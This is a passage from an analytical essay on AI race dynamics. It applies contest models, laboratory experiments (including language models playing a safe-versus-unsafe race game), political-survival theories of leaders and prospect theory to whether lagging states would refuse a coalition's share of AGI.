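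The model also shows why gambling is weak evidence of desperation. Under a simple condition, both players take risks when neither is far ahead, and one of them soon becomes dominant. Chen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about fund managers who compete for the year's best return. Trailing funds take as much risk as they can, and so does a leading fund with a small lead. Only a fund with a large lead cuts its risk. If the United States and China both made risky bets on AI while they were nearly level, these models could explain it even if neither country was desperate.

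### Choosing a different path

A laggard can also gamble by trying something the leader isn't trying. *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (Cabral, 2000) isolates this choice by giving two players equal, fixed research budgets and two research paths. In its example, two laboratories are looking for a better superconductor, and each picks a type of ceramic to test. The gap between them stays the same if they pick the same material, because it works for both or for neither. With different materials, one laboratory can succeed while the other fails.

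Suppose there are two paths, one that succeeds 50% of the time and one that succeeds 40% of the time, and the leader is on the better one. A laggard that follows the leader stays equally far behind whether the path succeeds or fails. If it takes the other path, it has a 20% chance of gaining a step (0.4 × 0.5, when it succeeds and the leader fails) and a 30% chance of losing one (0.5 × 0.6, when only the leader succeeds). The other path is more likely to widen the gap than to narrow it, but only that path gives the laggard a chance to catch up.

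The leader has the opposite interest, because its lead is safe as long as both laboratories succeed or fail together. Cabral compares this to a sailing race in which the leading boat "covers" the other by copying its course. The leader wants to match the laggard and the laggard wants to avoid a match, so each does worse if the other can predict its choice. When the paths are equally promising, both choose between them at random with equal odds. When one path is slightly better, the leader takes it more than half the time and the laggard less than half. The laggard therefore advances more slowly on average, and the gap tends to grow.

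A laggard can thus have good reasons to gamble and still expect to fall further behind, so later failure is weak evidence that the gamble was a mistake. For the same reason, a coalition could expect many lagging states that go it alone to become weaker rivals over time.

Cabral proved the result under narrow conditions. Two players choose at the same time, the total payoff is constant, and in the main version the leader is already far ahead. The two paths also have to be almost equally promising, because if one is much better, both players take it. That last condition may matter most for AI. A country that is trying to catch up and win has a reason to back an alternative to the leader's method if it considers several methods about equally promising, but not if it thinks the leader's method is far more likely to produce AGI.

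The order of moves could change the result too. Cabral conjectured that the gap would grow faster if the leader could see the laggard's choice before making its own, and that the laggard would benefit if it could see the leader's choice first. A lagging state that can study the leader's published research while hiding its own might get some of that benefit. Cabral expected strategy to become much more complicated with more than two competitors, as it does in sailing when the leading boat has several rivals to watch.

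Copying works just as well for the leader in the normal-distribution example. If both countries adopt methods with a spread of 2 and their results are independent, the laggard's chance of winning rises to 24%, because the leader might now do badly. If the leader instead copies the laggard's method exactly, so that both do well or badly together, the gap stays at 2 and the laggard can't win.

In *Risk-taking tournaments*, Nieken and Sliwka (2010) studied a two-person contest in which the outcomes of the players' risky options could be correlated to any degree. In their theory, whether a player should take a risk depends heavily on that correlation and on the size of the lead. Participants in their laboratory experiment mostly behaved as the theory predicted, so people can evidently follow the logic of such contests when the rules are simple and they can see the score.

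### Competitors who are too far behind

The players in these models can't quit, whereas a state can. Liu (2023), in *Hail Mary Pass*, added that option to a race for a single prize. The title refers to the long, hopeful throw that a losing American football team makes near the end of a game. Each player pays a running cost to stay in the race and can leave for good at any time. A player's progress, k, follows

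dk = (1 + aπ)dt + aσdw

where a is 0 if the player makes the safe move and 1 if it makes the risky one. The safe move produces steady progress at a rate of 1. The risky move changes the average rate by π, which may be negative, and adds random shocks, dw, whose size depends on σ. In the basic version, only the player who is ahead can make the winning breakthrough, so the follower has to overtake first.

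Liu found that the follower makes the risky move no matter how poor its average return, until the gap reaches a critical size and the follower drops out. The critical gap is larger when the prize is big compared with the running cost, and smaller when the risky move is worse. Without the risky move, the follower would drop out as soon as it fell slightly behind, because the chance of a lucky result is its only reason to stay.

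The leader normally plays safe if the risky move is worse on average than the safe one. If the risky move is somewhat better, the leader also takes it when the follower is close to quitting, to drive the follower out. A lagging state that is about to accept a coalition's offer could therefore face a more aggressive leader, at least if the leader is outside the coalition.

A player who quits Liu's basic race gets nothing. A state that could leave the AI race and still collect a coalition share would get much more for quitting, so by the same logic it should leave at a smaller gap. Liu did not analyse such an offer, but judging by the model, it could shorten the race even if it were worth less than winning, as long as it were worth more to the follower than its remaining chance of catching up, which shrinks as the gap widens.

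Evidence from sport also suggests that competitors gamble most when they are behind but still close to the leaders. Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, studied professional weightlifters, who announce the weight they will attempt before each lift, so the researchers could measure the risk an athlete took separately from the result. Athletes just behind the leaders took greater risks than those at the top, but risk-taking fell again further down the rankings. The comparison with a race for a single prize is imperfect, because a weightlifter who can't win may still care about finishing third instead of fourth. A middle power might likewise care whether it finishes third or tenth in AI, and would then have a rank it could lose by gambling.

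### Gaining speed by cutting safety

Risk in these contests means a wider range of results for the competitor who takes it. In discussions of AI races, it often means skipping safety work to finish sooner, which could harm everyone. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) modelled this choice in *Racing to the precipice*. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. That AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

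A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with an e of 1 considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster, while a team with an e of 0 values it as much as its own.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader's advantage is Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the laggard can overtake only by choosing a level below s − Δ, and winning that way is worth almost s − Δ. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The laggard prefers to overtake if

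s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e

The leader must therefore lower its safety level to Δ/e to keep its lead. If e is 0.5 and the leader's advantage is 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and its AI has a 60% chance of causing a disaster. With an advantage of 0.4, the chance falls to 20%. Once the advantage reaches 0.5, the leader can be completely safe, because the laggard would rather accept defeat than take the risks needed to win.

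The danger in this example comes from how close the competitors are, as in the model by Roussel and colleagues. The laggard never wins, so its willingness to cut safety affects the world only by forcing the leader to cut safety too. Armstrong and colleagues also found that adding teams can increase the danger, as can giving teams more information about one another's capabilities.

A gamble that lowers a competitor's average result appeals only to those who are behind. Cutting safety makes a team faster on average, so it may appeal to anyone with a rival close by. Neglecting safety would therefore not be enough to show that a lagging state was gambling for resurrection, since a leader under pressure might do the same.

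### An AI race in the laboratory

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) tested how people behave in a race of this second kind. Participants recruited online played in pairs, each acting as a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid 1.4 more units of experimental money in that round, whatever the other player did. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth onwards each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

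At the end of the race, only a player who had won or tied could suffer a setback, which meant losing everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the fraction of the player's moves that had been Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the 60% group, for instance, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in six of nine rounds faced a 40% chance of losing everything.

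The main analysis covered 338 participants and 2,888 decisions. Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered their predictions that people would choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people's attitudes to risk would predict their choices. Neither prediction held. Participants chose Unsafe 55.8% of the time in the 60% group, 56.4% in the 90% group, and 64.0% in a 10% group that the researchers added after the first results differed from their model's predictions. A caption in the paper reverses the direction of the difference for the 10% group, but the reported averages are clear.

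To measure attitudes to risk, the researchers had asked each participant to pick one of six coin flips, ranging from a guaranteed 28 units to an even chance of 2 or 70. These choices did not predict how participants played in the race. This fits the argument that a contest can make risk-taking worthwhile even for cautious people, but a single choice between small gambles may also be too crude to reveal a real effect.

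The title's claim about falling behind comes from an exploratory analysis, a search for patterns that the researchers made after their registered predictions had failed. They used a logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of a choice. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, players who were further ahead chose Unsafe less often. The coefficient was −0.296, which means the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 26% lower for each extra step of lead. The p-value was 0.048, just under the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. Without a control for the player's first-round choice, the coefficient was −0.238 and the p-value was 0.113, which is not significant.

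The pattern also depended on what the players had just done. The following results are sums of the coefficients from the version with the first-round control.

| Previous round | Coefficient for each extra step of lead | Change in the odds of choosing Unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both chose Safe | −0.296 | about 26% lower |
| Player chose Safe, opponent chose Unsafe | −0.078 | about 8% lower |
| Player chose Unsafe, opponent chose Safe | +0.170 | about 19% higher |
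| Both chose Unsafe | +0.205 | about 23% higher |

After a player's own Unsafe move, being behind was associated with fewer Unsafe choices. This situation was common, since participants chose Unsafe in 58% of the decisions analysed. In simpler regressions, which estimated one effect of position for all situations, the coefficient was slightly positive and not significant at the usual threshold. The claim that falling behind drives unsafe development is therefore much stronger than the evidence for it.

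Any effect of a player's position on their next choice is hard to measure, partly because Unsafe moves put a player ahead. People who habitually choose Unsafe will often be in the lead, which can hide or reverse the apparent effect. Fernández Domingos and Han accept that their estimates show associations, not causes. An experiment could isolate the effect of position by giving one randomly chosen player a head start.

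The rules also gave players who were behind an unusually strong reason to choose Unsafe. A player who expected to lose would earn 1.4 more per round by choosing it and would never face the setback. This makes the weak effect of position surprising.

In the 90% group, however, second place could be better than a tie for first, unlike in a race where the runner-up gets nothing. Over an average race of nine rounds, two players who always chose Unsafe would tie and expect only 6.8 units each, because both would probably suffer a setback. If one of them instead chose Safe once and Unsafe thereafter, that player would stay half a step behind and expect 16.6 units.

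The opponent's last move was the most reliable predictor of whether a player chose Unsafe. At an average gap, players who had just played Safe had about 1.8 times the odds of choosing Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. That looks more like matching a rival than a desperate attempt to recover, although fear of being overtaken could be one reason for matching. It also suggests that a rival's last move may influence a competitor more than the exact size of the gap.

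The experiment tested the trade-off in Armstrong and colleagues' model more closely than the one in Cabral's. An Unsafe move guaranteed an extra half step, so it didn't make progress more variable, and the uncertainty came only after the race. Fernández Domingos and Han also point out that the risk fell only on the player who took it, whereas an unsafe AI could harm people who never took part.

### Language models in the same game

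In August 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, published *Humans Are More Diverse*, a study of language models playing the same game. They first refitted the human data and got nearly the same numbers, including −0.295 for position. This confirms that the published figures follow from the data, but it doesn't test the result on new people.

Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 33%, while three Google Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. People chose Unsafe 56% of the time on average, but individuals ranged from almost always Safe to almost always Unsafe, whereas each model's style of play varied fairly little.

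Pham and colleagues examined how position affected choices in races with three to five players. Without any instructions about personality, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 19.7% of decisions when it was leading or tied for the lead and in 33.1% when it was last, as expected if players take risks to catch up. When the prompt described the company's executive as very willing to take risks, the order reversed, with 63.2% for leaders and 50.2% for those in last place. The researchers suspect that, as in the human data, some players were in the lead because they had often chosen Unsafe. Position made almost no difference for GPT-5.4-nano, which chose Unsafe in 83.6% of decisions when leading and 86.5% when last.

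The prompt's description of the executive mattered far more. Replacing the most cautious description with the boldest raised the rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A language model's choices in this game may therefore be better evidence of its instructions than of what it would do when behind.

It is also unclear how well language models follow the game. Pham and colleagues tested one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97.4% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22.2% of the time. The models in the main comparison may have had the same problem, but Pham and colleagues did not report the same test for them.

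Fernández Domingos and Han compared people's choices with an evolutionary model, in which strategies that earn more become more common. According to Pham and colleagues, the main version of that model predicts Unsafe play of 99.2% when the maximum risk is 10%, 98.0% when it is 60% and 1.9% when it is 90%. People played Unsafe far less often than predicted at the two lower levels of risk and far more often at the highest. To fit this behaviour, Fernández Domingos and Han had to assume a great deal of random variation in the choice of strategy. If governments responded to incentives as loosely as these participants did, an offer that made joining the better choice would persuade only some of them to join.

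### From individual players to states

The arithmetic of variance applies to states without any assumption about psychology. A government that is 2 points behind faces the same odds as a firm or a weightlifter in that position, if its benefits depend on finishing first and it has no credible share in a coalition to lose.

The behavioural evidence applies less well to states. Participants in the AI race experiment played alone for a few pounds, and after every round they saw exactly how far ahead or behind they were. Governments decide slowly and through many people, and they must guess how close their rivals are to a system that doesn't exist yet. A state that underestimated its position might give up on a race it could still win.

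None of these experiments offered players a guaranteed payment to leave the race. They show how people compete once in a contest, whereas a lagging state has to decide whether to compete. Liu's model comes closest because players can leave, but they get nothing if they do. Offering trailing players a fixed sum to stop, and varying that sum, would test the claim about coalition shares much more directly.

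The contest argument also works only if a method with a wide enough spread exists. In the normal example, a country needs a 6% chance of winning to refuse the coalition's share. To have that chance, it needs a spread of about 1.3 if it is 2 points behind, 2.6 if it is 4 points behind, and 6.4 if it is 10 points behind. A risky method that also lowered the country's average result would need an even wider spread.

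China might plausibly find a risky method that lets it catch up, since it would need only moderate luck. A middle power would need a method whose results varied enough to overcome a gap many times larger than the normal variation between research programmes. Either of the two leaders could also copy the method once it showed promise. The incentives of the contest alone therefore give a middle power much less reason than China to turn down a credible share, even though it is further behind.

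## When leaders gamble to keep office

A head of government chooses between a coalition share and a solo programme for the state, and may gain or lose from that choice for different reasons than the country does. If the public will remove any leader who accepts a junior role, a leader might launch a solo programme just for some chance of staying in power, even though it is bad for the country. Downs and Rocke analysed this problem in the case of war.

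### Judging leaders by results

Citizens want their leader to fight only wars that are worth fighting and to stop when a war is no longer worth it. They can't easily check, because the leader sees intelligence and military assessments that they don't. They also don't know whether the leader is adventurous or timid. Downs and Rocke argue that because citizens can't tell whether a decision was sensible when the leader made it, they have to keep or remove the leader according to how the conflict turned out.

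This rule produces errors even when everyone means well. A competent leader may make the best possible decision in a difficult case, have bad luck and lose office. That mistake harms both the leader and the citizens, who have dismissed someone they would have wanted to keep.

The rule also creates a reason to gamble, as a simplified example with invented numbers can show. Suppose keeping office is worth 1 to a leader and losing it 0, and launching a national AGI programme brings prestige worth 0.3 whatever happens later. A leader who could never lose office would launch any programme, however hopeless. If the public removes leaders whose programmes fail, a leader whose programme has a chance p of success launches it only if 0.3 + p is greater than 1, which means p must be above 70%. The threat of removal therefore prevents the most reckless programmes.

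Suppose a programme starts with an 80% chance of success but goes badly, and the chance falls to 5%. Cancelling it would count as failure, and the leader would lose their job. Continuing gives them a 5% chance of keeping it, so they continue, although the public would want to stop if it knew the odds.

The public could promise to forgive leaders who cancel failing programmes, but an eager leader could then launch any programme, enjoy the prestige and cancel it later. Downs and Rocke call the effect paradoxical because the threat of losing office that deters leaders from starting bad wars also makes them continue wars that well-informed citizens would end.

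### An offer that suits the country but not its leader

The same conflict can arise before a programme starts. As in the earlier example, let AGI be worth 100, a solo programme cost 1, and a loser get nothing. The coalition offers a share worth 5, and the state has a 5% chance of succeeding alone. But the public expects at least 10 and will remove any leader who delivers less.

| | Join the coalition | Go alone |
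| --- | --- | --- |
| Country's expected benefit | 5 | 4 |
| Leader's chance of keeping office | 0% | 5% |

The country should join, because its chance of success is below the 6% break-even probability. A leader who cares only about office should go alone, and would do so even if the chance were 1%. In that case, the country would give up a share of 5 for a programme with an expected value of zero.

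The public's demand can also prevent a bargain that would otherwise be easy to reach. If the country has a 5% chance of succeeding alone, and the coalition would lose 1 from facing a rival programme, any share between 4 and 6 would leave both better off. But the leader needs 10 to meet the public's demand, and the coalition has no reason to give that much.

Most leaders presumably care about their country as well. If a leader values staying in office at B, in the same units as the national benefit, the leader's own break-even probability is

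p* = (s + c) / (V + B)

This is 6% for a leader who places no value on office and 5% for one who values it at 20. It falls to 3% if office is worth 100 to the leader, as much as AGI is worth to the country, and to 1% if it is worth 500. A leader therefore has to value office very highly to back a truly hopeless programme. But a leader might discount national benefits that arrive long after they leave politics, which would make office count for relatively more.

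### When everyone knows the odds

Downs and Rocke trace the problem to what citizens don't know. Goemans and Fey (2008) showed in *Risky but Rational* that leaders may gamble even when nobody has private information, so publishing honest estimates of a programme's chances might not be enough to stop them.

They model two leaders in a dispute who care only about keeping office. Each depends on a selectorate, the group of people with a say in whether the leader stays. The outcome of the dispute, x, runs from 0 to 1, and in the simplest case each member of the selectorate supports the leader with probability x. The leader stays if more than half of them do. For a selectorate of n people, Goemans and Fey approximate the chance of this as

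Φ(√n(x − ½))

where Φ is the same normal probability as in the contest examples. Below the halfway point, an improvement in the outcome raises the leader's chances by more than an equal setback lowers them, and above it the reverse is true. The table uses a selectorate of 200 and compares a certain outcome with a coin flip that makes the outcome 0.2 better or 0.2 worse.

| Expected outcome | Chance of staying if the outcome is certain | Chance of staying with the coin flip |
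| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 8% | 46% |
| 0.6 | 92% | 54% |

The coin flip leaves the average outcome unchanged but makes the leader in the weaker position almost six times as likely to stay in office. Neither leader likes risk for its own sake, which also answers Fearon's doubt that many leaders are risk-seeking. Goemans and Fey point out that he meant leaders who like risk whatever their situation, whereas the leaders they describe seek it only when the expected outcome would remove them from office.

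Citizens would be better off if they could credibly promise not to remove leaders who start from a weak position. But they have no reason to keep that promise after a bad result, so leaders don't believe it. For a state that is behind in AI, this implies that telling the public the true odds of a solo programme might not stop a leader from choosing it.

Whether the two sides settle depends on whose supporters care more about the outcome. If the weaker leader's supporters would be content with little, the stronger leader can safely satisfy them. If they demand a lot, a large enough concession would endanger the stronger leader's job, so the stronger leader prefers to let the other side gamble. In a joint AGI project, an American president might likewise have to decide whether voters would tolerate giving an ally 10% instead of 2%.

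Goemans and Fey illustrate the model with the failed peace moves that preceded Germany's 1917 submarine decision. Britain's leaders needed the spoils of war less than Germany's did, partly because they were willing to reward working-class voters with political reform, including a 1918 law that more than doubled the electorate. Likewise, a leader who can offer the public something else it wants, such as better wages or new public services, should be less dependent on winning a large share of AGI.

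### Exile, prison and death

Leaders who lose office may retire comfortably or be executed. Goemans argued in *War and Punishment* that the fate leaders expected after losing office was a better explanation for why they kept fighting the First World War for four years than the risk of losing office, which could not explain it by itself.

Fear of punishment can push a leader in either direction. Suppose again that keeping office is worth 1 and a safe retirement 0, and that exile, prison or death is worth −9. Accepting the coalition's share means losing office, while a solo programme has a 5% chance of saving the leader.

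| What the leader expects after losing office | Value of joining | Value of going alone | Leader's choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe retirement in either case | 0 | 0.05 | Go alone |
| Safe retirement after joining, but a 10% risk of punishment after a failed programme | 0 | −0.81 | Join |
| An 80% risk of punishment in either case | −7.20 | −6.79 | Go alone |

In the middle row, a small risk of prison after an expensive failure is enough to make the leader accept the share. In the last row, the leader gains 0.41 by gambling, about eight times as much as in the first row, because success would save their life or liberty as well as their job. Punishment therefore encourages a gamble only when the leader expects to be punished after accepting the share too.

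*Which Way Out?* (Goemans 2008) presents evidence on how often leaders face such punishment, covering 2,130 leaders from 164 countries between 1919 and 2003. Its records are part of the Archigos dataset, which Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza describe in *Introducing Archigos*. The study separates regular exits, such as election defeats and term limits, from irregular ones, such as coups, revolts and assassinations. Goemans counted only punishments within a year of leaving office, so that they would mostly reflect what the leader had done in power.

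| Fate within a year | Regular exit | Irregular exit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No punishment | 92% | 20% |
| Exile, prison or death | 8% | 80% |

Of the leaders who lost office irregularly, 41% went into exile, 22% went to prison and 18% were killed. How a leader loses office therefore matters a great deal to the leader, and it depends on the type of regime. Democratic leaders lose office often but seldom violently. Autocrats rarely lose it by regular means, so the danger for them is a coup or revolt. Leaders of mixed regimes, which combine democratic and autocratic features, are more likely to be removed irregularly than either.

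Goemans then estimated how international conflict changes each risk. Defeat had no significant effect on regular exits, but it made irregular ones considerably more likely. A leader of a mixed regime who had seized power irregularly had an estimated 15% risk of irregular removal within a year if the country stayed at peace, and 37% if the leader started and lost a war. Over five years, the risks were 33% and 62%.

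Goemans concludes that these results refute Downs and Rocke, who assumed that punishment was "truncated", so a leader already facing removal had nothing worse to fear from defeat. The results count against the idea that unpopular leaders can start wars without personal risk. They are weaker evidence about leaders who are already losing a war, because they compare defeat with peace, and the leader in Downs and Rocke's account can only choose between defeat now and a chance of avoiding it.

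Goemans also finds that the gamble might benefit leaders who seized power irregularly in a transitional regime. At peace, such a leader has a 27% risk of irregular removal within three years. Starting an international crisis that stops short of war lowers the risk to 12% if the leader wins and 14% if it ends in a draw, and raises it only to about 30% if the leader loses. This is very close to the original bargain, in which the possible gain is large and the possible loss is small. But the benefit of winning a crisis was only weakly significant, and leaders choose which crises to start, so they may pick those they expect to win.

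Other work by the same researchers gives mixed support to the idea that leaders gamble to keep office. In *International Conflict and the Tenure of Leaders* (2004), Chiozza and Goemans found that war does not necessarily harm the leaders who wage it, even though it wastes their countries' resources, and that political institutions strongly affect who gains. But in *Peace Through Insecurity*, they found that leaders who were more likely to lose office started fewer conflicts. If insecure leaders routinely gambled, we would expect them to start more. The finding resembles the later evidence that distressed banks usually become cautious, and it suggests that an unpopular prime minister is not especially likely to bet on a national AGI programme.

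### Would anyone lose office over AI?

None of this research concerns technology, so applying it to AI is an inference. The mechanism works only if the public or a ruling elite would remove a leader for accepting a junior role in AI. It is hard to name a head of government who has lost office because the country was behind in AI. Leaders can easily excuse being behind because nearly every country is.

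Voters also judge governments on many things. Goemans notes that Winston Churchill, Bülent Ecevit and George H. W. Bush all lost elections after winning wars, because voters thought they had managed the economy badly. An AI breakthrough might not save an unpopular leader either. If a breakthrough secured re-election half the time, a programme with a 5% chance of achieving one would improve the leader's chances by only 2.5 percentage points.

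A leader could still suffer indirectly for being behind in AI. Goemans found that poor economic growth increases the risk of irregular removal, so a leader might be removed because a lag in AI reduced jobs and income, even if no one mentioned AI. The terms of a coalition could also provoke opposition, even if its financial value were generous. Most voters couldn't say whether their country deserved 5% or 10% of the benefits of AGI, but they would notice if the government closed a national laboratory or let a foreign power control its most important computers.

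The risk to leaders probably differs most between democracies and autocracies. Most democratic leaders can expect a safe retirement, so a middle power's prime minister who joined an unpopular project would mainly risk losing office. An autocrat might risk much more, but only if influential people treated being second in AI like a military defeat. Being behind in a technology doesn't discredit a ruler as visibly as losing a war, and it doesn't bring home an angry army. That could change quickly if a rival used AGI to humiliate the country.

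### Results that arrive after the leader has gone

A leader who is losing a war usually has to face the result within months or years. An AGI programme may take longer than a term of office, in which case the next leader would get the credit or the blame.

This delay weakens the incentive to gamble on success, but it creates another reason to go alone. Suppose the next election is in three years, but it will take six to find out whether the programme has worked. If the leader would lose the election by accepting a share, while announcing a solo programme would satisfy voters until then, the leader benefits from the announcement even if the programme has no chance of working, because voters won't find out that it failed until after the election.

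A leader who needs an AI programme to succeed has reason to fund it heavily, hire the best people and accept technical risks, while one who only needs it to exist can spend very little and avoid any test that might reveal how far behind it is. A grand announcement followed by a modest budget would therefore be poor evidence of gambling for resurrection.

Autocrats can generally plan further ahead. Goemans estimates that an autocrat who took office by regular means and stays at peace is almost certain to avoid regular removal for at least five years. The equivalent chance for a prime minister in a parliamentary democracy is 12%. He warns against putting much weight on these estimates, which are extremely uncertain, but the general difference is plausible. An autocrat is more likely to still be in power when a long programme ends, and so has more reason to care whether it succeeds.

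### Ministries and laboratories

A leader who has no reason to gamble may depend on people who do. If joining a joint project would close a national laboratory or put it under foreign management, the laboratory's director would lose their position. A solo programme with little chance of success would at least keep the laboratory open for a few more years. Goemans describes a similar motive among military officers, who may stage a coup after a defeat to prevent reforms that would end their careers, and calls such a coup a possible gamble for resurrection.

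The director usually can't make the decision but can influence it. Suppose the true chance of success is 3% and the laboratory tells the government it is 10%. A leader who cares only about the country, and knows that the break-even probability is 6%, will go alone in good faith, relying on a wrong estimate from a laboratory that is gambling.

*No Substitute for Experience* (2017) examines when leaders can catch such errors. All leaders rely on officials whose interests may differ from their own, which can lead to riskier decisions than the leader would want. Supervision helps, but it takes effort and can damage trust. Leaders who know a subject well are better at noticing what a proposal has left out, and this knowledge doesn't transfer easily between fields. The paper compares the Iraq wars of 1991 and 2003, in which many of the same officials advised two different presidents. It argues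 that George W. Bush's inexperience in foreign policy made his advisers' biases worse, whereas his father's experience had restrained them.

Few heads of government know much about AI, so they might struggle to challenge the laboratory's estimate. But others in government have reasons to oppose a solo programme. A finance ministry may want to avoid the cost, and researchers may prefer a joint project that gives them far more computing power than their own country could buy. The outcome depends on whose estimate the leader hears and whether anyone independent has checked it.

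### When joining protects the leader

If the public would be satisfied with less than the coalition offers, the leader's incentive reverses. The next table keeps the share at 5 and shows what a leader who cares only about office would do if the public demanded 10 or 3.

| Chance of solo success | Better choice for the country | Leader's choice if the public demands 10 | Leader's choice if the public demands 3 |
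| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | Join (5 against 4) | Go alone | Join |
| 30% | Go alone (29 against 5) | Go alone | Join |

The leader chooses according to the public's demand, regardless of the odds. With a demand of 3, joining guarantees the leader's job, while even a programme with a 30% chance of success would probably end it. The leader therefore turns down a gamble that would be worth almost six times as much to the country as joining. Downs and Rocke also recognised this danger, and they analysed ways to deter leaders who are too passive as well as those who are too aggressive.

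Joining a joint project may also spread the blame if it fails. The public knows who launched a failed national programme, but leaders in a joint project can point to each other and say that every comparable country made the same decision. A Dutch or Canadian prime minister could defend the share of about 2% in Forethought's proposal more easily if Japan and Germany had accepted similar terms than if they had stayed out or received 10%.

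A coalition that wants to recruit a reluctant leader could therefore try to change what the public expects instead of raising the share. It could invite similar countries together, place a data centre in each, or deliver some benefits before the next election. These measures protect the leader who signs the agreement, but an opposition politician could still campaign against it, win, and withdraw the country.

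## Whether falling behind is felt as a loss

The owners of an insolvent thrift and a leader about to lose office can both gamble without liking risk. Feeling a loss, by contrast, changes how much risk people will accept. A state that felt it had fallen behind might refuse a coalition share it would otherwise have welcomed.

### How prospect theory works

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced prospect theory in 1979 because people's choices between gambles often broke the rules of expected utility. They revised the theory in *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992) and fitted its formulas to new data.

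According to prospect theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point, such as what they have now or what they expected to have. A change matters less the further it is from that point, so a step from 10 to 20 feels bigger than one from 110 to 120. Losses weigh more than gains of the same size, which is called loss aversion. People also act as if unlikely outcomes were more likely than they are, and likely outcomes less likely.

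The value of a gain or loss, x, is

v(x) = x^0.88 for gains

v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for losses

The exponent of 0.88 makes people slightly less sensitive to larger amounts, and the 2.25 makes a loss hurt more than twice as much as an equal gain pleases. A second function turns each probability, p, into the weight that people give it:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

where γ is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. A 3% chance of a gain gets a weight of about 0.10, and a 97% chance of a loss gets about 0.89. For a gamble with one possible gain and one possible loss, the total value is the value of each multiplied by its weight, added together.

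These numbers are median estimates from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford. In three one-hour sessions, each student chose between gambles and sure amounts until a computer had found the sure amount that the student considered as good as each gamble. The median value for a 5% chance of winning $100 was $14, almost three times the average winnings of $5. To accept an even chance of losing $100, the students typically wanted an even chance of winning $202.

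In the result closest to gambling for resurrection, the students typically considered a 95% chance of losing $100 as bad as a sure loss of $84. They would therefore have refused to pay $90 to escape the gamble, even though its average loss was $95. Most students took risks to avoid a likely loss or win an unlikely prize, and played safe when a gain was likely or a loss was unlikely. Of the 25 students, 22 showed all four tendencies.

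### A sure 5 against a 3% chance of 100

Suppose a coalition offers a state a guaranteed share worth 5, while a solo programme has a 3% chance of winning 100. Assume also that the programme costs nothing and a losing state gets nothing. A risk-neutral state would need at least a 5% chance of winning to go alone, so it should take the share.

If the reference point is 0, the state sees both the share and the prize as gains:

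share: 5^0.88 = 4.1

gamble: 0.101 × 100^0.88 = 5.8

If the reference point is 20, perhaps because the state had expected a fifth of the benefits, the share is a loss of 15. Going alone then means either a gain of 80 or a loss of 20:

share: −2.25 × 15^0.88 = −24.4

gamble: 0.101 × 80^0.88 − 0.890 × 2.25 × 20^0.88 = −23.2

The gamble has the higher value in both cases. The next table also shows the results if the state uses the true probabilities of 3% and 97% instead of the weights.

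| Reference point | Share | Gamble with weighted probabilities | Gamble with true probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4.1 | 5.8 | 1.7 |
| 20 | −24.4 | −23.2 | −29.1 |

If the state weighs outcomes by their true probabilities, it takes the share whichever reference point it uses. So in this example the state gambles because it overweights a small chance, and seeing the offer as a loss is not enough to make it gamble.

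Moving the reference point from 0 to 20 actually makes the state slightly harder to tempt. The break-even probabilities show this more clearly.

| Reference point | Break-even with true probabilities | Break-even with weighted probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (the state expected nothing) | 7.2% | 1.6% |
| 5 (it regards the offered share as already its own) | 14.4% | 5.7% |
| 20 (it expected four times the offer) | 8.9% | 2.3% |
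| 100 (it expected to win) | 4.4% | 0.7% |

If a state's reference point is 20, giving up its share deepens an existing loss, and loss aversion more than doubles the weight of that added loss. Most of the prize lies above the reference point and counts only as a gain. If the reference point is 100, the whole prize counts as avoiding a loss, so loss aversion affects both sides of the gamble equally. The difference between losing 95 by keeping the share and losing 100 by failing also feels small. If the state judges the probabilities correctly, the break-even probability falls below the risk-neutral 5% only when the reference point is above about 76. Feeling behind would therefore encourage a gamble by itself only in a state that had expected most of what the winner gets.

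The row for a reference point of 5 may matter more to a coalition, because a state that already thinks of the share as its own would turn down a 3% chance even if it overweighted that chance. This gives the coalition another reason to deliver chips or money early, besides making its promises more believable. Once a government has built its plans around those benefits, it would lose something it already has by leaving the project.

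### How far to trust the small probability

The result depends heavily on the weight given to a 3% chance, so the accuracy of that weight matters. Tversky and Kahneman claim a good fit for their formula only between 5% and 95%, so using it at 3% is an extrapolation. They warn that people may greatly overweight very small probabilities or ignore them. A government that treated 3% as zero would take the share at every reference point in the table.

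Psychologists have also found that people tend to overweight rare events when they read the odds, but often underweight them when they learn the odds by repeatedly seeing the results. Part of the explanation is chance. Someone who watches 20 attempts that each have a 3% chance of success has a 54% chance of seeing no successes, and might conclude that success is impossible.

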